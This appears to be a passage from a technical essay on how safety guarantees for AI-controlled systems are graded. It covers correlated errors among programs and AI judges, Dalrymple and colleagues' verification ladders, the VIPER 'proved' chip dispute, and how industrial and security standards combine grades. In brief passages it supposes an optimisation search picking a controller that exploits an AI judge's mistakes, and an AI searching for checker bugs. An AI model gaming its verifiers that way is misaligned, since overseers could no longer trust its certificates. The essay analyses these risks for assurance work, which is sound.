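Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half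 of all the faults involved two or more programs.

The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other problems. They concluded that calculations which assume independence overstate the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

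Programmers can make the same mistakes without ever talking to one another, because some inputs are harder for everybody. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* credits this explanation to several papers from the 1980s. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. For two programs written independently:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

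Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term, which is enough if every input is equally difficult.

The same formula applies to reviewers of the plant's specification. Suppose that each reviewer misses a quarter of wrong specifications overall. A quarter of the wrong ones are hard to spot, and a reviewer misses 85% of these but only 5% of the rest. Both reviewers then miss 0.25 × 0.85² + 0.75 × 0.05², or about 18%, instead of the 6% that independence would give. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. If the doubt was 10% after the first reviewer approved, and reviewers never reject a good specification, a second approval lowers it as follows:

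| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Both miss a wrong specification | Doubt after the second approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2.7% |
| 0.21 | 10% | 4.3% |
| 0.64 | 18% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 10% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

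Choosing different models helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture. But they are also more strongly correlated between more accurate models, so better reviewers may be less independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

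These findings matter because AI has made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment again with writing many versions. But one model may write all of them, as well as the specification, the world model and the proof.

Suppose an AI misreads the plant's documents and mistakes the vented gas for nitrogen. It then writes a specification that covers only pressure and a world model that leaves out the air over the car park. The proof is valid, and every checker accepts it. If different people had written the specification and the world model, one might have included the gas and the other might have asked why. Wang and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale, when models copied a program's bug into its specification.

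When links share an author, their contributions to the harm-weighted bound can still be added, but each chance of harm has to include the cases where other links fail at the same time. If the same AI designed the alarms, the chance that they miss the gas is much higher than their ordinary failure rate.

Testing can't rule out common causes of failure when failure rates are very low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. The tests would take far too long, as would the 95 years of watching the vessel. Rare combinations do occur, as the two checker bugs that coincided in July 2026 showed, especially when an AI may be searching for them.

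Knight and Leveson recommended looking for common causes deliberately, as hardware designers do, instead of hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes. A mechanical relief valve is a good backup for the control computer because it shares no software, power supply or pressure gauge with it. To guard against an error in the specification, the plant needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the 10-bar limit, such as a gas detector in the car park.

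The weakest-link claim holds for the guarantee, which can be no better assured than its least assured link, if all the supports for one link are counted together as a single link. But the least assured link isn't necessarily the one most likely to hurt somebody at the plant. To find the most dangerous link, the engineers have to multiply the doubt about each link by the chance of harm and by the chance that the backups fail, over the whole time the plant will run.

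## What a single grade hides

Dalrymple and colleagues use separate scales for world models, specifications and verifiers. These scales don't combine into the single grade that a regulator would probably want for the chemical plant. Anyone who quotes a level from only one scale leaves out the other two and the hardware.

### The three ladders

These are the levels that matter most for the plant:

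| Ladder | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | 0: no explicit model; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: a causal model that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved to fit the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
| Specification, 0 to 7 | 1: human judges go by intuition; 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
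| Verifier, 0 to 10 | 1: ad hoc tests; 3: randomized tests built from a template | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: a search with a known coverage so far; 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof because people need to read only the checking program.

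One system can be at several levels of the same ladder at once. Developers might model their sensors at level 5 and the people around the system at a much lower level. The plant's engineers might have an audited model of the vessel but little more than a guess about what the night shift does, so a grade of "world model: level 3" could describe only part of their model.

The ladders also depend on one another. Level 5, the top of the world-model ladder, requires a proof that holds in every possible world, including those where the valve is welded shut and no controller can keep the pressure under 10 bar. The engineers could prove only that the controller sends the command to open whenever the gauge reads 8 bar or more. To reach Level 5, they would have to settle for this much weaker specification, which covers the controller's inputs and outputs but not the pressure.

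The paper gives no rule for combining the three levels into one, and it has no ladder for hardware. It ranks approaches by how much safety they would provide "if successfully implemented", so a high level isn't evidence that anyone has implemented the approach successfully. Experts can fully audit a model and still overlook the sticking valve. In early July 2026, an engineer whose certificate had passed Lean's official kernel could have claimed a level 9 verifier, even though a flaw in that kernel let people prove anything.

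### Two controllers with a level 9 verifier

Suppose two teams each build a valve controller and advertise "level 9 verification". The audited version uses equations that chemists and valve engineers have checked, and its specification is the 10-bar limit. The black-box version uses a neural network trained on years of plant records to simulate a day at the plant. Its specification is the sentence "nobody in or near the plant gets hurt", and an AI reads a description of each simulated day and decides whether the sentence is true of that day.

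| | Audited version | Black-box version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 3 | 1 |
| Specification | 3 | 2 |
| Verifier | 9 | 9 |
| The certificate limits the chance that | the modelled pressure passes 10 bar | the AI calls a simulated day unsafe |
| Lowest of the three levels | 3 | 1 |

(Proving such a limit for two large neural networks would be very hard, but nothing in the definition of level 9 rules it out.)

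Both certificates might give a figure of one in a million, but the figures measure different things. If the valve never stuck while the plant was collecting its records, the simulator may never show it sticking, and an engineer can't find out by reading the network. In the audited version, she can check whether the equation for a stuck valve is missing. The AI that judges the simulated days can also make mistakes, and a search through thousands of controllers may pick one that benefits from those mistakes.

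The black-box version could still be better in one respect. Its specification covers toxic gas over the car park if the simulator tracks the gas and the AI recognizes the danger. The audited version's specification covers only pressure. A narrow specification at level 3 can therefore omit a harm that a vaguer one at level 2 would cover.

Taking the lowest level gives 3 for the audited version and 1 for the black-box version. That is probably the right order, and a better summary than 9 for both. But taking the minimum works only if the levels share one scale, and nobody has shown that level 3 for a world model is worth the same as level 3 for a verifier. A third team could use the same equations and the same 10-bar limit but run only randomized tests, which is level 3 for a verifier. Its lowest level would be 3, the same as for the team with a proof.

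World-model levels stop at 5, so raising a verifier from level 5 to level 10 cannot change the minimum, even though Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees begin at verifier level 8.

Dividing each level by the top of its ladder doesn't solve the problem, and it can reverse the order of two systems. Take one system with a world model at 3 and a specification at 5, and another with both at 4, each with a verifier at 9:

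$$\min(3,5,9)=3 \;<\; \min(4,4,9)=4$$

$$\min\left(\tfrac{3}{5},\tfrac{5}{7},\tfrac{9}{10}\right)=0.60 \;>\; \min\left(\tfrac{4}{5},\tfrac{4}{7},\tfrac{9}{10}\right)\approx 0.57$$

Neither calculation is more correct, because the numbers show only the order of the approaches on each ladder. Splitting one level into two would change the result again.

Dalrymple and colleagues come close to a common scale in their diagrams, which colour approaches green if they belong to the guaranteed-safe family, yellow if they may qualify or nearly do, and red if they don't. Taking the worst colour across the three ladders makes sense, because green means roughly the same thing on each. But three colours can't distinguish between many systems, and they describe the approaches rather than how well anyone carried them out.

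### A chip sold as proved

In the late 1980s, a British microprocessor called VIPER was sold with a one-word grade, "proved". Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear plants. They kept it simple and made it halt whenever it detected an error. According to a newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), the laboratory's director called it "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design".

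The designers described the chip at four levels of detail. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the chip's memory and registers. The major-state level breaks each instruction into steps, the block level divides the chip into components such as the arithmetic unit, and the gate level describes the circuit. To prove the design correct, they had to connect the circuit to the top level.

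| Connection | Work done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major states | A complete machine-checked proof | Any check of the arithmetic |
| Top level and blocks | A formal analysis of what the blocks do for each instruction | A proof that the results match the top level |
| Blocks and gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case |

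Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, did the formal work in the first two rows. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reported the one complete proof, which took six months and more than a million steps of inference. The proof exposed mistakes in the major-state description that weren't in the chips themselves. For instance, the description had the chip check whether the previous instruction was illegal, instead of the one it had just fetched. One of the designers had already "proved" this faulty description correct by hand.

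The complete proof established much less than buyers might have thought. Both levels use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof does not check what that unit does and would have succeeded even if VIPER added numbers incorrectly.

For the circuit, the designers used a method they called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other is, so a single test with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. With enough such tests, a simulation can cover every case. But checking the carry in a 32-bit adder this way takes on the order of 2³⁴ tests, or 17 billion. The designers therefore tested the arithmetic unit in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit.

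NASA paid for an outside review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which concluded that VIPER had been extensively simulated and informally checked, but not formally verified. Brock and Hunt also pointed out that the top-level description leaves out resets and what happens when the memory fails to respond, so even a complete proof would not have covered some of the chip's safety features. In a foreword, VIPER's project leader accepted that the proof was incomplete in several areas of arithmetic.

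In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn had already objected that one advertisement, which claimed the gate-level design had been proved, could be called false. Like Smith, she stressed that a proof concerns written descriptions, not the chip itself, and her own work showed how a description can go wrong. The designers had supplied the block level partly as a drawing, and when she translated it into logic, she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and found the mistake only later, while looking through it unsystematically.

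Customers took the word "proved" seriously. In 1990 an Australian company that was building railway-crossing controls around VIPER threatened to sue for misrepresentation, according to a press report circulated by Windley (1990). In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English firm with a licence to sell VIPER software, sued the Ministry of Defence. Charter went out of business that spring and dropped the case, so no court ruled on whether VIPER's design had been proved.

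MacKenzie notes in *Knowing Machines* that VIPER was selling badly anyway, because it was slow and many buyers preferred familiar processors, even ones with known bugs. Nobody had found a design error in the chips. A defence minister told Parliament that VIPER was the best design available for safety-critical uses, and that the ministry wasn't using it in any of its own safety-critical systems (Hansard, 1991).

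VIPER may well have been more reliable than its competitors, but "proved" was a bad description of the evidence because buyers couldn't tell from it that the arithmetic was the weakest part. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, defended the word by arguing that most mathematicians' proofs aren't fully formal either. That is true, but mathematicians at least claim to cover every case, and VIPER's designers had not shown that their simulations did. In April 1991 the ministry issued a standard that separated "formal proof" from "rigorous argument", a distinction that would have avoided some of the trouble over VIPER.

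### The case for one grade

A regulator has to make a yes-or-no decision. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which will require a conformity assessment before companies can use AI for purposes such as approving loans or deciding on medical care. Buyers also need a way to compare dozens of products. If they get four grades for each, many will average them, and an average can hide one very bad grade behind three good ones.

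Taking the lowest grade as the overall grade avoids that mistake. If the engineers grade every link on a common scale, an overall "medium" means that no link is below medium. For VIPER, the lowest grade among the three connections would have been something like "informally checked", which is a fair description. But the minimum is reliable only if it includes every link. The audited controller's 3 leaves out the hardware, so a cautious regulator would give the hardware the lowest grade until someone examined it.

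But a regulator can make a yes-or-no decision without a single grade. She could require at least level 3 for the world model, level 3 for the specification and level 8 for the verifier, plus a separate test for the hardware. The audited version would meet the first three requirements, and the black-box version would fail on its world model and its specification. She needs no common scale, because she never compares a level on one ladder with a level on another. She does have to justify each threshold, and she can set a higher one where failure would do more harm.

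A single grade is also easy to detach from its conditions, such as the valve proof's limit on the starting pressure.

### What AI Assurance Levels grade

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an American non-profit that works on independent audits of the most advanced AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the organization wants to make such audits effective and universal. He and more than 30 other researchers proposed a scale for these audits, called AI Assurance Levels, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The levels run from AAL-1, an audit of limited duration, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would still work if the developer tried to deceive the auditors.

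The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that level 1 roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders run limited tests with restricted access. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", which presumably means good enough for governments that don't trust one another.

These levels grade the audit, not the AI. Auditors at level 4 might conclude that a system is dangerous, and a safe system might have had only a level 1 audit. At the plant, the level would depend on how long the inspectors stayed, what they could see and whether the company could have fooled them, so a regulator would also need to know what they found.

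This is useful information that the three ladders don't provide. A developer's verifier could be rated level 9 even though no outsider has examined it. The AAL scale comes closer to measuring assurance, meaning how well evidence supports an assumption. But auditors may spend months on the specification and only an afternoon on the chips, so it would be better to report a separate level for each link.

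Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which Dalrymple and colleagues use to describe risk, rank AI systems by how dangerous their capabilities are, with higher levels for more dangerous systems. "Level 3" alone could refer to an audited world model, a set of randomized tests, a demanding audit or a dangerous AI, depending on the scale.

### Assurance without degrees

Assurance, as Kang and Kim define it, has no levels. They first fix a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules, in which a machine can check proofs. A statement is assured in that system if somebody has a proof of it, and otherwise it isn't. People have to choose the system before the statement, because otherwise they could add the statement itself as an axiom.

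By this definition, a controller that has passed a million tests but has no proof is not assured to any degree. Kang and Kim call such a system a "lucky guesser". The definition removes almost all the distinctions between levels of the verifier ladder, because approaches at levels 1 and 7 both leave the general claim unproved. At level 9, the claim that the risk in the model is at most one in a million is fully assured, and the one in a million is part of that claim, not a degree of assurance.

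Tests can amount to a proof if they cover every case and somebody has shown that they do. Kang and Kim note that a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking all of them would prove it safe, though for any ordinary computer this would take far too long. VIPER's designers could have met the same standard for the parts they simulated by proving that their 6,000 patterns covered every case, but not by running another 6,000 without such a proof.

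The definition is a good test of whether a design counts as "proved". It helps less in choosing between the two valve controllers, because both have assured guarantees about their own models. The controllers differ in how well their models and specifications fit the plant.

People can also be unsure whether they have a proof at all, as Lean's users were in July 2026, or whether the formal system is consistent. And a manager choosing between a controller with ten years of successful use and one with ten minutes has good reason to prefer the one with ten years, even if neither has a proof. It seems best to treat having a proof as a yes-or-no matter, and to use degrees for the assumptions the proof depends on.

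### Fuller statements

The shortest way to improve a single grade is to add the name of the weakest link, as in "medium, limited by the specification", so engineers know where the evidence is thinnest. Identifying the weakest link requires grading all the links on a common scale, and that link may not be the most dangerous one.

A profile gives a separate grade for each link. For the audited controller it might read "specification medium, world model medium, verifier high, hardware not graded". A single number would have hidden the fact that the hardware was not graded. One profile is better than another if it is at least as good on every link and better on at least one, so the audited version's profile of 3, 3 and 9 is better than the black-box version's 1, 2 and 9. The two systems whose ranking depended on the arithmetic have profiles of 3, 5, 9 and 4, 4, 9, and neither is better than the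 other. To choose between them, a buyer must decide whether a bad world model or a bad specification would do more harm at her plant.

A list of assumptions gives the most detail. Cohn wanted anyone who calls a system "verified" to state which features the proof leaves out, how detailed the descriptions are, and what the proof assumes about starting conditions and normal operation. Engineers can add the name of somebody who is answerable for each assumption. At the plant, part of the list might look like this (the entries are invented):

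| Assumption | Evidence | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Staying under 10 bar prevents serious injuries | Review of past accidents | Site safety manager |
| Pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second | Two years of records | Process engineer |
| The valve stops the rise within 4 seconds | Monthly tests | Maintenance manager |
| The certificate is valid | Four current checkers accept it | Software engineer |
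| Nobody has tampered with the control computer | Locked room, weekly inspection | Security manager |

Naming the assumptions matters because they can become false after the plant opens. A grade from opening day stays the same while the valve wears out, but a maintenance manager who knows what was assumed about the valve may notice that it now takes 5 seconds. Names also help expose gaps between teams. VIPER's manufacturers and its verifiers apparently worked from different descriptions of the chip. Brock and Hunt found no formal connection between the block-level versions in two languages, although the argument for the chip depended on those versions agreeing.

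Dalrymple and colleagues favour this kind of openness. They write that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every premise behind a claim that the risk is acceptable, and regulators can then challenge those premises. A long list has drawbacks, though. Few buyers will read a hundred entries, and those who do may not know which ones matter. A manager can sign for an assumption without checking it, and an assumption that nobody thought of won't be on the list, so nobody will have signed for it.

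The engineers can use more than one of these forms. They could give the regulator a profile to compare with her thresholds and attach the list for anyone who wants to know what a grade is based on. Making the list may be the most useful part, since a site safety manager who has to sign that 10 bar is the right limit has a reason to ask where the gas goes.

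## How safety and security standards combine grades

Regulators had to turn several grades into one decision long before anyone proposed safety proofs for AI. Governments have graded operating systems since the 1980s and encryption devices since the 1990s, and engineers grade the safety equipment on machines and in chemical plants. Depending on the standard, they take the lowest grade, count how many parts have that grade, add up probabilities of failure, or keep the grades separate.

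### Taking the lowest grade

A cryptographic module is a chip, card or program that encrypts data and guards the keys. From 2001 the US government graded these modules under the FIPS 140-2 standard, which covered 11 areas such as physical security and user authentication. Laboratories tested each module area by area, on a scale from 1 to 4. *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the overall level as "the minimum of the independent ratings received in the areas with levels". The module also had to meet every requirement in any area without levels.

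Suppose one module is at level 3 in every area except physical security, where it is at level 2, and another is at level 2 in every area. Both are level 2 overall. A bank that keeps its modules in a guarded room would do better with the first one, because the guards make up for its lower physical security. A shop with a card reader on the counter might worry mostly about somebody opening the casing, and both modules are at level 2 for that.

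NIST warned buyers that the rating for one area may matter more than the overall rating, depending on where the module will be used and what it has to withstand. The certificates therefore listed the individual ratings beside the overall one.

FIPS 140-3 replaced this standard in 2019. It takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which has the same four levels and the same number of areas, 11, though some of the areas differ. A module still gets a level for each area, and its overall level is still the lowest of these. A newer edition of ISO/IEC 19790 came out in February 2025, but NIST's page *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, last updated that November, still refers to the 2012 edition. According to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, certificates under the old standard lost their active status on 21 September 2026.

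The minimum covers only the areas that somebody grades. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), a module needs at least level 1 in every area that applies to it. Physical security doesn't apply to a module that is only software, which is reasonable. But "non-invasive security" doesn't apply to anybody by default, because NIST has not yet set any requirements for it. This area concerns attackers who learn a key without opening the device, for example by measuring how much power it uses or how long it takes. A module could therefore be level 3 overall and still give away its key through timing, much as seL4's confidentiality proof left out fine-grained timing. (A manufacturer that has built in a defence can describe it under another heading.)

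NIST is much stricter about unvalidated modules. US agencies must treat data encrypted by such a module as if it were unencrypted. NIST applies this cautious treatment of a missing grade to whole modules, but not to the area it leaves out. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

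### Counting the weakest parts

ISO 13849-1 is a standard for the control systems that keep machines from injuring people. It has five performance levels, from a, the lowest, to e. Each level covers a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d runs from one in ten million to one in a million, and level c from one in a million to three in a million.

Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* describe a simplified procedure for parts connected in series. Engineers find the lowest level among the parts, count how many parts are at that level, and look up the result:

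| Lowest level among the parts | Overall level if few parts are at it | Overall level if more are |
|---|---|---|
| a | a (up to 3 parts) | no level allowed |
| b | b (up to 2) | a |
| c | c (up to 2) | b |
| d | d (up to 3) | c |
| e | e (up to 3) | d |

Pilz's *Normative Basis* (2012) works through a safe-stop function with three parts, all at level e, so the function is also at level e. In a press that stops when a hand breaks a light beam, the light sensor, the controller, the switch that cuts the power and the brake might all be at level d. Because four parts are at the lowest level, the stop function would get level c, whereas the minimum rule would give it level d.

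The table is a shortcut for adding the parts' failure rates. Pilz notes that the table's values come from the middle of each level's range. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of level d is about 0.32 in a million per hour. Three such parts add up to 0.95 in a million, which is just inside level d, and a fourth raises the total to 1.26 in a million, which is level c.

Because the table uses typical values, it can be too strict or too lenient. Four parts near the good end of level d, at 0.11 in a million each, add up to 0.44, so the press qualifies for d, but the table rates it lower. Three parts near the bad end, at 0.9 each, add up to 2.7, which is level c, but the table gives d. The table also ignores every part above the lowest level present. With three typical parts at level d and two at level e, the sum is slightly over one in a million, which is level c, but the table still gives d.

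Manufacturers can also change the result by repackaging parts. If one sells the press's controller and power switch as a single unit at level d, the press has three parts instead of four and returns to level d, although the machine and its probability of failure are unchanged. The table penalizes engineers for dividing a system into more parts, whereas they could gain by doing so under the minimum rule.

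Engineers who know the failure rates can skip the table and add them. Even then, the overall level can't be higher than that of the lowest part, because a performance level also depends on things that don't have a failure rate, such as how carefully people wrote the software. (The table comes from earlier editions of the standard. The latest, ISO (2023), has a clause of its own on combining subsystems.)

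### Adding probabilities, with limits

Suppose the chemical plant's engineers install a separate system that closes the feed pipe if the pressure reaches 9.5 bar. It needs a sensor, a logic unit to interpret the reading and a valve to shut the pipe. Systems like this come under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. For a system that acts only occasionally, the standard uses the average probability that it fails when needed, or PFD. The engineers add the three parts:

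$$\mathrm{PFD}_{\text{system}} \approx \mathrm{PFD}_{\text{sensor}} + \mathrm{PFD}_{\text{logic}} + \mathrm{PFD}_{\text{valve}}$$

The failures that matter most are dangerous ones that stay hidden until somebody tests the part. If these occur at a rate λ and the engineers test every T hours, a failure has on average been there for half the interval when they find it, so a single part has a PFD of about λT/2. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists failure rates for a pressure transmitter, three logic modules and a shut-off valve with its solenoid. With one of each and a test once a year, ignoring repair time, they give:

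| Part | Hidden dangerous failures per million hours | PFD | Level of the part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.5 | 0.0022 | SIL 2 |
| Logic modules | 0.019 | 0.00008 | SIL 4 |
| Valve and solenoid | 2.1 | 0.0092 | SIL 2 |
| Whole system | 2.6 | 0.0115 | SIL 1 |

Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 means a PFD between one in 10 and one in 100, and each higher level, up to SIL 4, lowers that range tenfold. Every part meets at least SIL 2 by this measure, but the whole system fails about once in 87 demands, which is only SIL 1. The minimum rule would have overrated it as SIL 2. A buyer who saw only "SIL 1" wouldn't learn that the valve accounts for 80% of the total PFD, or that testing twice a year would bring the total down to 0.0057, in the range for SIL 2.

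The engineers could also put another valve on the same pipe, in parallel with the first. If the two failed independently, their combined PFD would be about 0.0001. If one failure in ten disabled both, it would be about 0.001, nearly all of it from the shared failures.

Adding is only part of the standard. Engineers could make almost any sum look good by choosing optimistic failure rates or promising very frequent tests. IEC 61508 therefore also limits the level by the system's architecture, meaning how many parts can fail before the system does. One route to this limit uses the safe failure fraction, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, write as:

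$$\mathrm{SFF}=\frac{\lambda_S+\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_S+\lambda_{DD}+\lambda_{DU}}$$

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, such as a valve that shuts for no reason, λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the system detects, and λ_DU is the rate of dangerous failures that it doesn't detect. For the valve and solenoid these are 3.9, 0.4 and 2.1 per million hours, so the fraction is 67%. In a worked example for valves, PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) explains that SIL 3 requires two valves if the fraction is at least 60%, and three if it is lower.

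Suppose the engineers keep the single valve but test everything once a week. The sum falls to about 0.0002, which is in the range for SIL 3, but with one valve they can still claim at most SIL 2. The transmitter may limit them to a lower level if it is a complex device, as a neural network would very likely be, because the limits are tighter for complex devices than for simple ones whose failure modes are fully defined.

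Improving a valve can lower its safe failure fraction and so increase the number of valves required. A new valve that stuck exactly as often as the old one but shut by mistake less often, with 2 safe failures per million hours instead of 3.9, would have a fraction of only 53%. SIL 3 would then require three valves instead of two, although the new valve would be no more dangerous. According to PTQ, designers and manufacturers have always tried to show a fraction of at least 60%, to avoid paying for another valve. The standard also has a route that relies on field data about the device instead of the fraction.

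The remaining requirement concerns mistakes in design. ABB, which makes such systems, lists it as systematic capability, and it applies both to the parts and to the method by which people designed the whole function. A system gets a level only if it meets the requirements for that level on all three counts:

$$\mathrm{SIL}=\min\left(\mathrm{SIL}_{\text{sum}},\ \mathrm{SIL}_{\text{architecture}},\ \mathrm{SIL}_{\text{systematic}}\right)$$

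So IEC 61508 adds failure rates where they are available and takes the minimum where they aren't. Suppose somebody wrote 12 bar instead of 9.5 in the requirements for the shut-off system. The vessel could then burst even if every part worked perfectly. The 0.0115 doesn't include that mistake, because it isn't a part failure that occurs at some rate per hour. To deal with such mistakes, the standard prescribes how carefully people have to specify, design and check the system, and it requires more care at higher levels.

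### Keeping features and assurance apart

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, known as the Orange Book, sorted computer systems into classes from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Each class combined security features with assurance that they worked. A1 required the same features as B3 and differed mainly in requiring formal methods in the design. No class fit a simple product with formal verification, because the classes that required strong evidence also required elaborate features for handling military secrets.

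The European criteria of the early 1990s, called ITSEC, used one label for features and another for assurance, which was graded from E0 to E6. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.51 and 4.0, for example, had earned an Orange Book C2 and an ITSEC E3/F-C2, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). F-C2 stands for roughly the features of the American class C2, and E3 for how thoroughly evaluators had checked them.

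An international standard, the Common Criteria, has since replaced both. It has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A separate document, often a *protection profile* that many products share, describes the features and the threats. Neither the level nor this document is much use without the other. Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave an example in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. A customer needs software that always paints the screen black. A company sells a program that very reliably paints it red, and gets the program evaluated at EAL4. The program deserves its grade but doesn't do what the customer needs.

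Shapiro was writing about Windows 2000, which got its EAL4 in October 2002. In an interview, Microsoft's vice-president Mike Nash described this as "the highest level of security evaluation", over the broadest set of uses, that any operating system had achieved. The requirements came from NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency had derived from the Orange Book's class C2. It is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for protection against casual or accidental attempts to get past the controls. The agency expressly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. It also assumed that:

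- administrators are neither careless nor hostile;
- users cooperate;
- every other computer that the system communicates with is under the same management and the same security rules.

Connecting a Windows 2000 machine to the internet violated the last assumption. Shapiro advised buyers not to connect it to the internet, run e-mail on it, or install software from anyone they didn't trust completely. He concluded that the evaluation gave them strong evidence that the system met an inadequate set of requirements.

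The official report, NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), also states most of these conditions. The US evaluation scheme wrote there that it expected the system to run in "a relatively benign environment", although users might try to get round the controls. The evaluation covered Windows 2000 with its third service pack and one particular fix. So an administrator who installed the next security patch was, strictly speaking, no longer running the evaluated system. (The evaluators had also checked Microsoft's procedure for repairing flaws, which helps somewhat.)

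Shapiro overstated one part of his case when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The criteria at that level called for evaluators to look at part of the source code. According to NIAP, the evaluators also ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations, then wrote their own tests for areas that seemed poorly covered. Shapiro was also building a rival research system, which he expected to reach EAL7. But he acknowledged that no standard profile for operating systems was more complete at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems weren't good enough either.

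Shapiro's criticism of the profile holds up better. The profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft exceeded its assurance requirement by reaching EAL4. In a mailing-list reply, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) said that this step was significant because evaluators at EAL4 check whether the design documents address the requirements. The step raised confidence that Windows met the profile, but it did not make the profile more demanding. He also complained of "grade inflation" because the profile described its intended level of risk as "moderate", which he thought buyers should read as "low".

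The Controlled Access Protection Profile derives its objectives from general policies, such as letting only authorized users in, and lists no explicit threats. Readers therefore had no list of threats to check the requirements against, which made a missing threat hard to notice. The US scheme archived the profile in December 2009, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*.

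In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) answered that protection profiles are optional and had not caught on as expected, and that people often overstate what an EAL means for a product's security. Both points make Shapiro's warning more important. Without a shared profile, the company can write the requirements for its own product, so a buyer has even more reason to read them before looking at the grade.

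### What carries over to AI guarantees

Taking the lowest grade, or counting how many parts received it, requires a common scale, and adding requires a failure rate for each part. All three rules also require a fixed list of parts or areas, because a new entry could change the result.

| What the rule needs | For specification adequacy | For world-model fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| A common scale | None yet, though people could agree on one | None yet, though people could agree on one |
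| Failure rates | Error rates on benchmarks, but none for a particular plant | Good figures for some equipment, none for omissions |
| A fixed list | No complete list of possible harms | A list of stated assumptions, which may be incomplete |

The common scale is the easiest to create. The levels for cryptographic modules match across areas because a working group from government and industry decided in the early 1990s what each level would require in each area. Nobody has done this for the ladders of Dalrymple and colleagues, but a similar group could decide what "level 2" should mean for a specification and for a world model, perhaps by asking what evidence would justify running a plant with people nearby. A minimum over those levels would be only as good as the group's judgement.

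Failure rates exist for only part of the world model. Engineers can add the sticking rate for this type of shut-off valve to the model and the proof, but no handbook gives a rate for engineers forgetting that valves can stick. The 61508 Association takes its figures for the transmitter and the valve from a handbook by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. Because those figures don't come from the plant's own valve, they may be wrong for one that handles a corrosive gas.

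A specification doesn't wear out, so its adequacy changes only if the plant or its surroundings do. Error rates on contest problems are only a rough guide to how likely it is to be inadequate, so the engineers would do better to follow IEC 61508 and leave the specification out of the sum. They could then set requirements for how people write and review it, and let the result limit the overall grade. This would at least keep them from adding a guess of 0.10 to a measured 0.0115 and reporting the total to four decimal places, which overstates its precision.

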